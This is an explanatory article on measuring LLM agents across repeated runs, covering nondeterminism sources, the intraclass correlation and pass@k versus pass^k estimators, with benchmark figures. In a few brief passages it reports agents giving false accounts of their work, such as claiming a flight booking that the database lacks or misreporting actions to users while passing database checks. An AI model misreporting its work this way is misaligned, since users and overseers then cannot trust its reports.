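# Evaluating LLM agents across repeated runs and over time with feedback

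## What a single run of an agent cannot show

An LLM agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it search files, run commands, edit code or query a database, read the results, and choose its next step. This software is called the harness, or "scaffold" in many papers. It supplies the tools, assembles the text that the model reads at each step, and keeps any memory the agent has. "Agent" means the model and harness together, because the harness can greatly affect the agent's score. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that the coding model Devstral-2 scored 63.8% in one harness and 35.4% in another on the same 500 tasks.

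Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are collections of tasks with a fixed rule for deciding success. Most published scores come from running the agent once on each task. But an agent may succeed on a task in one run and fail in the next, and it may do better or worse after feedback or practice. To measure any of this, evaluators have to let the agent try more than once and decide what it may carry over between tries.

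### One task, run twice

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 2,294 tasks built from real issues (bug reports and feature requests) in 12 Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent receives the text of an issue and the project's code from before the issue was resolved. One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The agent must make it possible to loop directly over a Paginator, a Django class that splits a long list into pages. This requires adding one method in the right place.

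Bjarnason and colleagues gave this task to Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, in a minimal harness with access to a command line. The harness sends the model the issue, and the model writes some reasoning and a command. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the conversation, which the model reads before writing its next command. This continues until the agent has finished its patch, the set of lines to add and remove. The trajectory is the complete record of model outputs, actions and environment responses.

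Then the verifier, which in SWE-bench is a test suite, checks the agent's patch on a clean copy of the project. Some of the tests failed before the original developers fixed the issue and passed afterwards. The others passed both before and after the fix, and they check that the patch hasn't broken anything. A typical task has one test of the first kind and 51 of the second, and the agent has to pass them all. The agent's own account of its work doesn't affect the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same point with a flight-booking agent, which may report a successful booking when the database holds no reservation.

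Two runs of the Paginator task began with the same 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). Bjarnason and colleagues had set the model's temperature to 0, which in theory makes it always choose the most likely token and so produce the same output every time. The wording first differed, slightly, at token 94. One run then searched a single file, inserted the method in the wrong place, broke the Python syntax and failed. The other searched the whole directory, read more of the code and passed. A benchmark with one run per task would have recorded either the failure or the pass, without showing that the other result was possible.

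A run is one complete execution of an agent on a task from a fresh start, and an attempt is one submitted answer. In SWE-bench each run contains a single attempt, but a protocol that lets the agent revise its answer allows several attempts in one run. Some publications use other terms. Anthropic, for example, calls a run a "trial", a verifier a "grader" and a trajectory a "transcript".

### Where the habit of one run came from

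The habit of relying on a single run goes back to tests of short code generation. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. The model reads a description of a function and writes the body, and unit tests check it. Much of the field took its headline score, pass@1, from this work. Pass@1 is the probability that a single sample succeeds, averaged over problems. But Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem to estimate their scores. They reported their model's success probabilities on three of the problems as 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With one sample from each, the model would most likely have passed the first and failed the other two, which would then have looked equally hard.

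Two years later, Jimenez and colleagues generated one patch per task, citing the expense. They followed the pass@1 precedent in using greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. This was defensible because their models wrote the whole patch in one response, which greedy decoding should in principle reproduce. Evaluators still ran each task once after agents replaced single responses with long chains of actions. Bjarnason and colleagues describe a single run per task, usually called pass@1, as standard in research papers, model releases and leaderboards.

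Evaluators run agents only once per task because repeated runs are expensive. The 60,000 runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected used 25.58 billion tokens, or about 426,000 per run, whereas a HumanEval answer takes a few lines. One run per task can also be enough to compare two agents. They calculate that it generally reveals a ten-point difference on a benchmark of this size.

Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* that scoring one response to one fixed input worked well for translation or question answering, where the prompt and the answer contain nearly all the evidence. It fits agents less well, because an agent's actions change what it sees next, so the evidence arises during the run. They also surveyed interactive benchmarks and found that many record the whole trajectory but then reduce it to final success or failure.

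### Two agents with the same score

Suppose two agents each score 50% on a benchmark of 100 tasks. Agent A has an even chance of solving each task. Agent B always solves the same 50 tasks and never the others.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success on a given task | 50% on all 100 tasks | 100% on 50 tasks, 0% on the other 50 |
| Expected score, one run per task | 50% | 50% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five runs | about 97% | 50% |
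| Tasks solved in all five runs | about 3% | 50% |

A team with a reliable test suite could complete nearly every task with Agent A by running it five times and keeping whatever passes. Five runs of Agent B cost five times as much as one and complete no more tasks. But if the agent issues refunds to customers, Agent B is much better, provided someone can tell in advance which half of the tasks it handles. The two lower rows correspond to pass@k (at least one of k independent runs succeeds) and pass^k (all k succeed).

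The difference between the agents lies in where their variation sits. Within-task variance is variation in outcome between runs of the same agent on the same task, and all of Agent A's variation is of this kind. Between-task variance is variation in the agent's true success probability from one task to another, and all of Agent B's is of that kind. If $p_i$ is the success probability on task $i$ and $\bar p$ is the average over tasks, the two always add up to the same total:

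$$\text{mean of } p_i(1-p_i) \;+\; \text{variance of } p_i \;=\; \bar p(1-\bar p).$$

The total is 0.25 for both agents. One run per task is enough to estimate $\bar p$, and therefore the total, but not to split it. A second run is enough to start splitting it, because Agent A would repeat its first result on about half the tasks and Agent B on all of them. Real agents fall between these extremes, as the three HumanEval probabilities suggest.

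### Four questions and four designs

Testing whether an agent succeeds every time requires independent runs. Before each run, the tester deletes the workspace and opens a new session, so that the agent starts the same task without files or notes left over from earlier runs. In their survey *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025) treat consistent success as a condition for trusting agents in high-stakes work, and they consider success in all k runs a better measure of consistency than success in at least one run.

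A single run cannot show whether an agent can repair a failed attempt. A developer who received the broken Paginator patch would have seen a syntax error at once and returned the patch with the error message. Independent runs, however many, don't reveal what the agent would have done next. Testing this takes successive attempts with feedback, a design that *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) formalises. Before each new attempt, the model sees all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them, and the series stops at the first success or after K attempts. The paper varies the feedback, which may be the verdict alone, the verifier's raw output (failed tests, error traces, unmet rubric items), or a critique by another language model or by the model itself.

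In this design, feedback is information about an attempt that the agent has already submitted. The tester therefore controls it and has to report it. Coding agents also routinely run their own tests and react to the results within an attempt, but this does not count as feedback here.

*MINT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested models over several turns with tools and with written feedback from GPT-4. In the tools-only setting, Claude 2 scored 26.4% with one turn and Claude Instant scored 12.1%, but with five turns Claude Instant led by 45.9% to 39.9%. Someone who used the single-turn scores to choose between them for multi-turn work would have picked the model that did worse at five turns.

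A run that ends after one request cannot show whether an agent can keep its own code sound as requirements change. Users who accept a patch come back with further requests, and the agent must then build on code it wrote earlier. Testing this requires many rounds in one workspace, where a round is one instruction and its assessment. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks of 5 to 15 rounds, and the agent keeps the same files and conversation throughout. Every task includes at least one correction and one new requirement that conflicts with an old one. After each round, the verifier tests every requirement still in force, including those from the first round. The benchmark uses fail-stop scoring, in which the first failure ends the sequence and all later rounds count as failed.

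*EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep extending web applications that they built themselves, distinguishes extension from repair by whether the request changes. In some benchmarks, the agent repeatedly improves its work against one fixed request, which is still repair. When the request changes, the agent has to preserve old behaviour while adding new behaviour, and it can fail at that even if it repairs individual faults well.

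To test whether experience helps an agent later, the tester lets it finish a task and keep what it has learned, then has it either restart the same task (repeated episodes) or move on to a different one (a task sequence). *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) used repeated episodes, resetting a simulated household after each trial but keeping the agent's written reflections on its mistakes. Over 12 trials, the agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks. *StreamBench* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2024) gave models long sequences of different questions and told them only whether each answer was correct. It found that a memory of their own correct answers raised the models' average accuracy on medical diagnosis from 52.9% to 70.6%.

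A model may improve in such tests by recalling something from its training rather than by learning from experience. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote 20 text games with unfamiliar rules that the agent has to discover by playing. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Ten games stay identical in every episode. The other ten keep the underlying rule but change the characters, objects or layout, to test whether the agent learned the rule or memorised a sequence of moves.

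The table sets out what the tester has to fix for each design.

| To find out whether the agent... | Design | Reset before the next try | Retained | What the agent is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| succeeds every time | Independent runs of one task | Workspace, conversation and memory | Nothing | The task, and nothing about earlier runs |
| can repair a failed attempt | Successive attempts with feedback, up to a limit | Nothing in the conversation; the tester must choose and report whether files go back to their starting state | Earlier attempts and the feedback on them | That the attempt failed, with as much detail as the feedback mode allows |
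| can keep its own work sound | Many rounds in one workspace | Nothing | Files and conversation from all earlier rounds | The next instruction (under fail-stop scoring, its arrival implies that the last round passed) |
| improves at a task with practice | Repeated episodes | The environment, which returns to its start | Memory of earlier episodes, in whatever form the harness keeps it | What happened during play and the final score, but not the rules |
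| carries experience over to other tasks | Task sequence | The task, which is new each time | Memory of earlier tasks and results | Whether each answer was correct, or richer feedback if the tester allows it |

The "retained" column needs the most care, because small changes there turn one design into another. Li and colleagues ran the model Kimi K3 through their games in two otherwise similar set-ups. In the first, the harness discarded each episode's record before the next; in the second, it put the full record of earlier episodes into the prompt. On a normalised scale, the average score rose by 0.3 points between the early and late episodes without the records and by 16.9 points with them. The first set-up amounts to independent runs, even if the experiment is labelled otherwise. Shen and colleagues deliberately make a similar change in a secondary test, where they set the workspace before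 each round to the state that a reference solution would have left. The instructions are the same, but the agent now builds on someone else's correct code, so the result no longer shows whether it can work with code it wrote earlier.

Evaluations that use a series of revisions or episodes also need independent repetition, because a whole series can go well or badly by luck, just as a single attempt can. Li and colleagues play each game through three times, starting each trial with the agent's memory empty, and Shen and colleagues make four independent attempts at each chain of rounds. The unit to repeat is the whole series. Ten episodes in which the agent carries its memory forward count as one observation of how it learns, because each episode depends on those before it.

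## Why identical runs give different results

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much a benchmark score varies when the agent, tasks and settings stay the same. They used SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench, and three models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with further training for agentic coding) and the much larger Devstral-2. They tested each model in two harnesses, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, zero and a recommended setting. They ran every task ten times in each of the 12 configurations, producing 60,000 trajectories.

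The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. The gap was widest for Devstral-2 in nano-agent at temperature 0, which scored 60.6% in its worst run and 66.6% in its best. This gap tends to grow with the number of runs, so the standard deviation is a better figure to apply to other studies. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. A published gain of two points from one run of each agent could therefore be luck, and by the paper's calculation, it takes about nine runs per agent to detect a gain of that size reliably.

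All three models are open-weight (anyone can download and run them), and all the tasks come from one coding benchmark. Both harnesses keep the whole conversation in the model's context. Many production agents compact it instead, for example by replacing old messages with a summary. The experiment doesn't show whether compacting makes runs more or less alike.

### Token sampling

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every candidate token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities and draws from them:

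$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

$T$ is the temperature. Lowering it towards 0 shifts all the probability to the highest-scoring token.

One different token can change an agent's command and everything that follows from it, whereas in a single written answer it may change only the wording. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of the same task typically diverge within the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent at temperature 1, the median split came at the fifth token. The two Paginator runs, which ended in opposite results, diverged at token 94 over whether to "search for the Paginator class" or "check the Django source code". An early split doesn't mean a run will fail, since nearly all pairs of runs split early, including pairs that both succeed.

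Setting the temperature to 0 delayed the split between runs (to a median of token 56 for DeepSWE-preview) but didn't prevent it. The standard deviation of the score rose in four of the six model and harness pairs and fell in none. The setting also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score from 31.4% to 20.4% in nano-agent and from 34.4% to 19.2% in R2E-Gym, while Devstral-2's score hardly changed. An evaluator who chooses temperature 0 for reproducibility may still get scores that vary between runs, and those scores may not fairly represent the agent that people will use.

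### Rounding in the model server

The remaining variation at temperature 0 starts with arithmetic. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. BF16, a 16-bit format common in model serving, can represent 1 and 1.0078 but nothing in between. Adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives 1, because the result rounds down after each step. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is large enough that adding it to 1 rounds up to 1.0078.

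An error this small matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. On one hardware set-up, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged. They ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of graphics processor (GPU) type, number of GPUs and batch size, which is how many requests the server processes together. One model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or a little under three problems. On a 500-problem test, the same model varied by about 1 point. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation on AIME'24 disappeared. These models wrote single answers, so the figures don't transfer directly to agents, which encounter many more near-ties.

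The order of addition can change between identical requests even on the same server. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this to batch size in ordinary model serving, rather than to the common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. The server groups incoming requests, the size of the group depends on how many other people are using it, and the software splits its sums differently for different group sizes. In a test with a large Qwen model, 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0 produced 80 different completions. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

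After the company replaced the relevant routines with versions that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. On a smaller model, a test workload took 42 seconds with the new routines instead of 26. The developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, also name batching as the main cause in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). SGLang now has a deterministic mode.

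Deterministic serving is useful for debugging, but it can't replace repeated runs. It reproduces one outcome exactly but doesn't show how often the agent would succeed if the model had picked a different word along the way. Yuan and colleagues recommend several runs at a normal temperature where the budget allows, and 32-bit arithmetic for anyone limited to a single run at temperature 0.

### Tools and machines

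An agent's results also depend on the computers that run its commands. A web service may refuse a request because of a rate limit in one run and respond in the next, or a container (the isolated environment where the agent works) may run out of memory.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. The strictest setting killed any container that exceeded the task's recommended memory, even for a moment, while the loosest had no cap. From the strictest setting to the loosest, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5% and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

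Raising resources to three times the recommended amount cut errors to 2.1% but barely changed the success rate, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that, success rose faster than errors fell, because the agent could now install large packages or run tests that need a lot of memory. Repeating runs averages out the noise from brief memory spikes that crash some runs but not others, but it can't reveal that a resource limit is making the test harder by ruling out an approach in every run. The effect depends on the tasks. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

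Anthropic also noticed, though it did not measure the effect, that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because response times change with traffic. If so, ten runs launched together will give more similar results than ten runs spread over a week, because they share the same conditions.

Benchmark maintainers can remove some of this variation. Terminal-Bench 4.0 adopted Anthropic's calibration method, gave every task an eight-hour limit and repaired 19 tasks, some of which had unreliable environments or verifiers. It produces fewer timeouts and errors than the previous version.

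Evaluators must decide how to count the failures that remain. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim et al., 2025) scored every timeout as a wrong answer, since a user would get no answer either. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia et al., 2026) excluded runs that failed for infrastructure reasons, to measure the agent alone. Both choices are reasonable, but they can give the same agent different scores and amounts of variation.

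### Simulated users

In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, a second language model plays the customer. It receives private instructions, such as which items to return, and talks to the agent. Because this model also samples its words, the agent receives slightly different customer messages in every run.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on 115 retail tasks with four different models as the customer, with three runs each. With the customer model fixed, the standard deviation of the agent's score between runs was 1.2 to 3.5 points. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the customer raised the agent's score from 67.0% to 75.9%.

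In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) found a larger effect with GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks. Its mean score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 across seven customer models. They ran each task once per customer, so some of that spread is ordinary run-to-run noise, but 15 points is far more than noise alone would likely produce on so many tasks. The customer broke at least one of its instructions in 24.4% of the agent's successful conversations, most often by volunteering information too early. One customer opened by giving a name and phone number that the agent was supposed to ask for. Early disclosure hardly changed the success rate, but the agent made about one fewer tool call in successful conversations, so a task can become easier without much change in the score.

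*AppWorld-UL* (2026) reports more reassuring results. Changing the simulated user's model gave standard deviations of only 2.2 and 1.4 points on the benchmark's two scores, and a manual review found 4 wrong replies among 312. A simulated user that mainly answers the agent's questions may have fewer chances to alter a task than one that opens and steers the conversation. In either case, changing the simulated user's model effectively creates a new version of the test, so evaluators should keep the model fixed and report which one they used.

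### The verifier

Verifiers that run code can be very consistent. Sediqin and colleagues took saved outputs from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks in 11 fields, and ran each grading script five times on the same output. All five verdicts matched on each of the 108 tasks. But consistent grading on one occasion doesn't guarantee that the published score was right, since between 2 and 9 recorded passes per model failed when regraded.

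When a language model is the judge, its sampling and its preferences can both affect the result. In *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov et al., 2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same pairs of trajectories, with each pair containing one trajectory from each model. The judges chose different winners in 23% of comparisons. In 18% of all comparisons, each judge preferred the agent from its own model family, and in 5% each preferred the agent from the other family.

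Mustahsan and colleagues used a model as judge and didn't test whether it would grade the same answer the same way twice. They expect any inconsistency in its grading to be small, but some of the inconsistency they attribute to agents may come from the judge.

### Which tasks vary

AgentLens tests coding assistants on 16 scenarios, many of them based on interviews with programmers about their recent work. Each scenario has two versions, one with a relaxed simulated user and one with an irritable one, which makes 32 combinations. Podivilov and colleagues ran the model GLM-5.1 five times on each combination and counted how often it passed the automatic checks.

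| Passes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of combinations | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

Half of the combinations gave mixed results, but the overall quality score, which combines the automatic checks with judges' ratings, barely varied. It averaged 67.28 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 0.94. The automatic checks accounted for 60.5% of its variance, so the score varied more with whether the agent finished the job than with the judges' ratings. The researchers picked a mid-range model to expose instability, and a stronger or weaker one might well show less.

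Sediqin and colleagues found the variation in a smaller share of tasks. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, which sorts scores into pass, partial and fail. Between runs, 22 tasks changed category. The standard deviation of the score was 0.007 on the median task and 0.350 on the tasks that changed category. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once and 12 of them every time. They also ran five agents on 50 of the tasks, and the share that changed category ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Sonnet 4.6. Closed models, which Bjarnason and colleagues had not tested, evidently vary as well.

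Sonnet 4.6's results differed greatly between the two sets of runs. Its first series implied that about 13 of the 50 tasks would change category, but 23 did in the second. Five runs are too few to identify unstable tasks reliably. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on a task, it has only a 41% chance of showing mixed results in five runs, and otherwise the task looks stable. A task missing from a list of unstable tasks may therefore still be unstable.

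### The intraclass correlation

Psychologists and medical researchers have long used the intraclass correlation to judge whether repeated measurements agree. Mustahsan and colleagues proposed it for agents. It is the between-task variance $\sigma_b^2$ divided by the total variance, which also includes the within-task variance $\sigma_w^2$:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}.$$

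The ICC is 0 for Agent A, which has an even chance of solving each task, and 1 for Agent B, which always solves the same half of the tasks. For Sonnet 4.6 on the 87 tasks, Sediqin and colleagues measured a between-task variance of 0.143 and a within-task variance of 0.040, so the ICC is 0.143 / 0.183 = 0.78. The other 22% of the variance in recorded scores depends on which run was saved.

Mustahsan and colleagues ran most of their agents 64 times per question on two benchmarks, GAIA (questions that require reasoning and tools) and FRAMES (questions whose answers draw on several documents). Across GAIA's three difficulty levels, the ICC ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest. They follow a convention from medical research that treats values below 0.5 as poor and 0.75 or more as good.

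With few runs, the ICC estimate tends to be too high. Mustahsan and colleagues use the variance of the tasks' average scores as the between-task variance, but with $T$ runs per task, each average still contains noise with variance $\sigma_w^2/T$. Their ICC estimate for GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions fell from 0.428 with two runs to 0.304 with 64. Subtracting $\sigma_w^2/T$ from the variance of the averages corrects for this noise. The correction lowers the ICC for the AgentLens counts in the table from 0.44 to 0.37, and would lower the 0.78 for Sonnet 4.6 by at most 0.01.

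The ICC should also be reported with the within-task variance, because it measures only the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks. On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-5 had an ICC of 0.629, about twice that of GPT-4o, but its within-task variance was also higher. This variance works out at about 0.094 for GPT-5 and 0.044 for GPT-4o. The chance that two runs disagree on a question is twice the variance, so two runs would disagree on about 19% of questions for GPT-5 and 9% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o therefore seems to have been the more consistent agent, although Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 was. GPT-4o was consistent mainly in failing, since it answered only 6.6% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 has the higher ICC because its success rate differs much more from question to question.

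### Why a saved success overstates the agent

Suppose that an evaluator runs each task once, keeps the tasks that passed and runs those again. Tasks on which the agent usually succeeds are more likely to be in this group, but so are tasks on which it was lucky. A task with success probability $p_i$ enters the group with probability $p_i$, so the expected success rate on the second run is the mean of $p_i^2$ divided by the mean of $p_i$. For pass/fail scores this simplifies to

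$$\bar p + \text{ICC}\,(1-\bar p),$$

where $\bar p$ is the average success probability. Among the tasks that failed the first time, the expected success rate is $\bar p\,(1-\text{ICC})$. Recorded passes hold up completely only when the ICC is 1.

Sediqin and colleagues observed this. Sonnet 4.6 had 15 recorded passes among the 87 tasks, and 5 of them changed category when the agent ran again, with scores averaging 0.31 below the recorded one. The recorded failures that changed category averaged 0.48 above. These directions are expected, because a passing score has little room to move except downwards. Over all tasks the drops and rises nearly cancelled, so the benchmark average was reliable even though many individual passes were not. In one medical task, GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect recorded score, and its five further runs scored 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0.

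Repetition was one of four checks in that study. The other three tested whether the grading script reproduced the recorded pass, whether the agent had worked out its answer rather than copied or invented it, and whether its closing report was true. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes on Agents' Last Exam satisfied all four checks, compared with 76 of 180 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The most common reason for rejection on Terminal-Bench was instability, with 68 of the passes having at least one failure in five runs. Requiring success in all five runs is strict, since an agent with a 90% success rate would often fail at least once.

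The same effect can mislead a team that is testing an update. With the AgentLens figures for GLM-5.1 (a 72.5% pass rate and an ICC of 0.37), about 17% of recorded passes would fail on a rerun and about 46% of recorded failures would pass, even if the update had changed nothing. A team that reran only its old passes could therefore mistake this variation for regressions, or for fixes if it reran only its old failures.

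## Scoring repeated runs: pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Running an agent repeatedly on each task gives a success count, such as 6 out of 10. Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k turn these counts into a benchmark score. They can rank the same agents in opposite orders because each measures success for a different way of using an agent.

### Three ways of using an agent

Suppose an agent has a true success probability $p$ on one task and its runs are independent. Then

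$$\text{pass@}1 = p, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

Pass@k is one minus the chance that all $k$ runs fail. If each run succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.6$, pass@1 is 0.6, pass@3 is 0.936 and pass^3 is 0.216.

Pass@1 fits deployments where the agent gets one try and the user must accept the result. Pass@k fits when the agent can try up to $k$ times and something can reliably recognise a success, such as a test suite that picks out the working patch. It also assumes that failed tries do no harm, which is reasonable for a broken patch that a developer can discard, but not for a bank payment to the wrong person, which is hard to reverse. Pass^k fits repeated use where every failure counts, as when an agent has to complete the same routine transaction correctly every day. All three assume that the agent starts afresh each time. If it learns why its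 last attempt failed before trying again, Seq@K is the relevant measure.

### Estimating the scores from a few runs

Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so evaluators estimate the scores from $c$ successes in $N$ runs. The standard estimators are

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{N-c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}},$$

where $\binom{a}{b}$ is the number of ways to choose $b$ items from $a$, and is zero when $b$ is larger than $a$. The formulas go through every group of $k$ runs that the evaluator could have picked from the $N$. With 6 successes in 10 runs and $k = 3$, there are 120 such groups. Four contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 4/120 = 0.967. Twenty contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 20/120 = 0.167.

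A simpler calculation is to cube the observed success rate of 0.6, which gives 0.216. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that this amounts to drawing three runs with replacement, so the same run can count more than once. Of the 1,000 possible ordered draws, 280 contain a repeat. Because a repeated run has the same outcome each time, 34% of these draws are all successes, compared with 17% of draws of three different runs.

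The error doesn't average out over many tasks. Suppose the true success rate is 0.6 on two tasks, and the agent succeeds in 5 of 10 runs on one and 7 of 10 on the other. The observed rates still average 0.6, but their cubes, 0.125 and 0.343, average 0.234 instead of 0.216, because the overestimate on the second task is larger than the underestimate on the first. The bias can become large at high $k$. If an agent completes a task 90% of the time, its true pass^20 is 12%, but raising the observed rate from 20 runs to the 20th power gives 26% on average. Using the observed rate to calculate pass@k makes the score too low on average.

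The standard estimators are unbiased, meaning they are right on average over many repetitions of the evaluation. A single estimate can still be far from the true value.

They also need at least as many runs as $k$. Five runs per task give no direct estimate of pass^60 and little information about it, because an agent with a 90% success rate on a task will often pass all five runs but has only about a 0.2% chance of passing 60 in a row. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) instead fits a smooth distribution of success probabilities (a mixture of Beta distributions) to the counts from all tasks together and calculates the scores from that. In its tests on mathematics and science questions, the reference scores came from 80 runs per question. With five runs and $k = 60$, the method's average error over pass^k and a related summary of pass@k was 1.4 to 6.6 points,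 depending on the dataset, compared with 12.9 to 14.8 for the shortcut.

These were single answers rather than agent runs, and the result depends on the fitted distribution having roughly the right shape. When $N$ is at least $k$, Tironi and colleagues recommend the standard estimators.

### Score each task, then average

An evaluator has to calculate pass@k or pass^k for each task and then average over tasks, because averaging the success rates first can give a different answer. Agent A has an even chance on every task and Agent B always solves the same half, so both have an average success rate of 50%. Raising that average to the fourth power gives 6.25% for both. Calculated task by task, pass^4 is still 6.25% for Agent A, because every task contributes $0.5^4$, but it is 50% for Agent B, because half the tasks contribute 1 and the other half contribute 0.

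For Agent B, 6.25% is the chance of succeeding on four tasks in a row when each is picked at random from the benchmark. Pass^k measures success on repeated runs of the same task, so a high pass^k doesn't mean the agent will get through a day of varied tasks without a failure.

Bjarnason and colleagues estimated all three scores from their ten runs per task. Devstral-2 in the nano-agent harness had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. If it had the same 63.5% chance of solving each task, its pass@5 would be 99.4% and its pass^5 would be 10.3%. Much of its success therefore came from tasks it solved nearly every time. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym was less consistent, with a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%.

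### From τ-bench to Thinkingbox

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. They argued that pass@k suits code generation, where unit tests can identify a working solution, but customer service needs consistency. In one task, the simulated customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items from the same order. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, and the customer prefers whichever saves more money. The agent passes only if it makes the one correct change to the database and tells the customer both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64.

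The best agent tested, built on GPT-4o, had a pass^1 (the same as pass@1) of about 61% on the retail tasks and a pass^8 below 25%. These scores are out of date, since much stronger models have replaced GPT-4o.

More recent figures come from Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks that Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) describe in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. The tasks cover retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. The agent talks to a simulated user and works with company databases. It fails if it misses a required change or makes an extra one. The researchers ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task, restoring the databases before each run. The table shows seven of the models.

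| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20, unbiased | pass^20, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 16.2% | 22.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 88.6% | 20.1% | 25.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% | 46.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 7.5% | 10.9% |

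GPT-6 Astra closely resembles Agent B, and Kimi K3 closely resembles Agent A. Their pass@1 scores differ by less than a point, well within the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. But GPT-6 Astra passed 231 tasks every time, never passed 147, and had mixed results on 129, while Kimi K3 had mixed results on 408. Kimi K3 would be the better choice for a company that could check every result and retry safely, and GPT-6 Astra for one that needed the same task to work every time.

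The two columns for pass^20 differ because Li, Ko and colleagues raised each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, which gives a biased estimate. With 20 runs and $k = 20$, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks that the agent passed every time, which for GPT-5.4 is 128 of 507. The researchers knew about the bias, but they pointed out that the unbiased estimator gives zero to any task with fewer than $k$ successes and so hardly separates weak models. A smaller $k$ would have solved this without the bias, since 20 runs are plenty for estimating pass^5. The ranking in these seven rows is the same under both estimates.

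On 477 of Thinkingbox's tasks, the verifier checks only the databases, so an agent can pass even if it tells the user something false about what it did. The models accessed through a commercial service generally ran at medium reasoning effort, and another setting might change their scores.

### What fine-tuning improved

Li, Ko and colleagues also trained Qwen3.8-27B by reinforcement learning on 187 separate tasks, rewarding it when a run passed all the checks. Milletarì and Kundu compared the original and trained models on the benchmark and found that the trained model had a higher pass@1 in all five scenarios.

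| Scenario | pass@1 before | pass@1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 53.4% | 62.7% |
| Car insurance | 47.9% | 56.5% |
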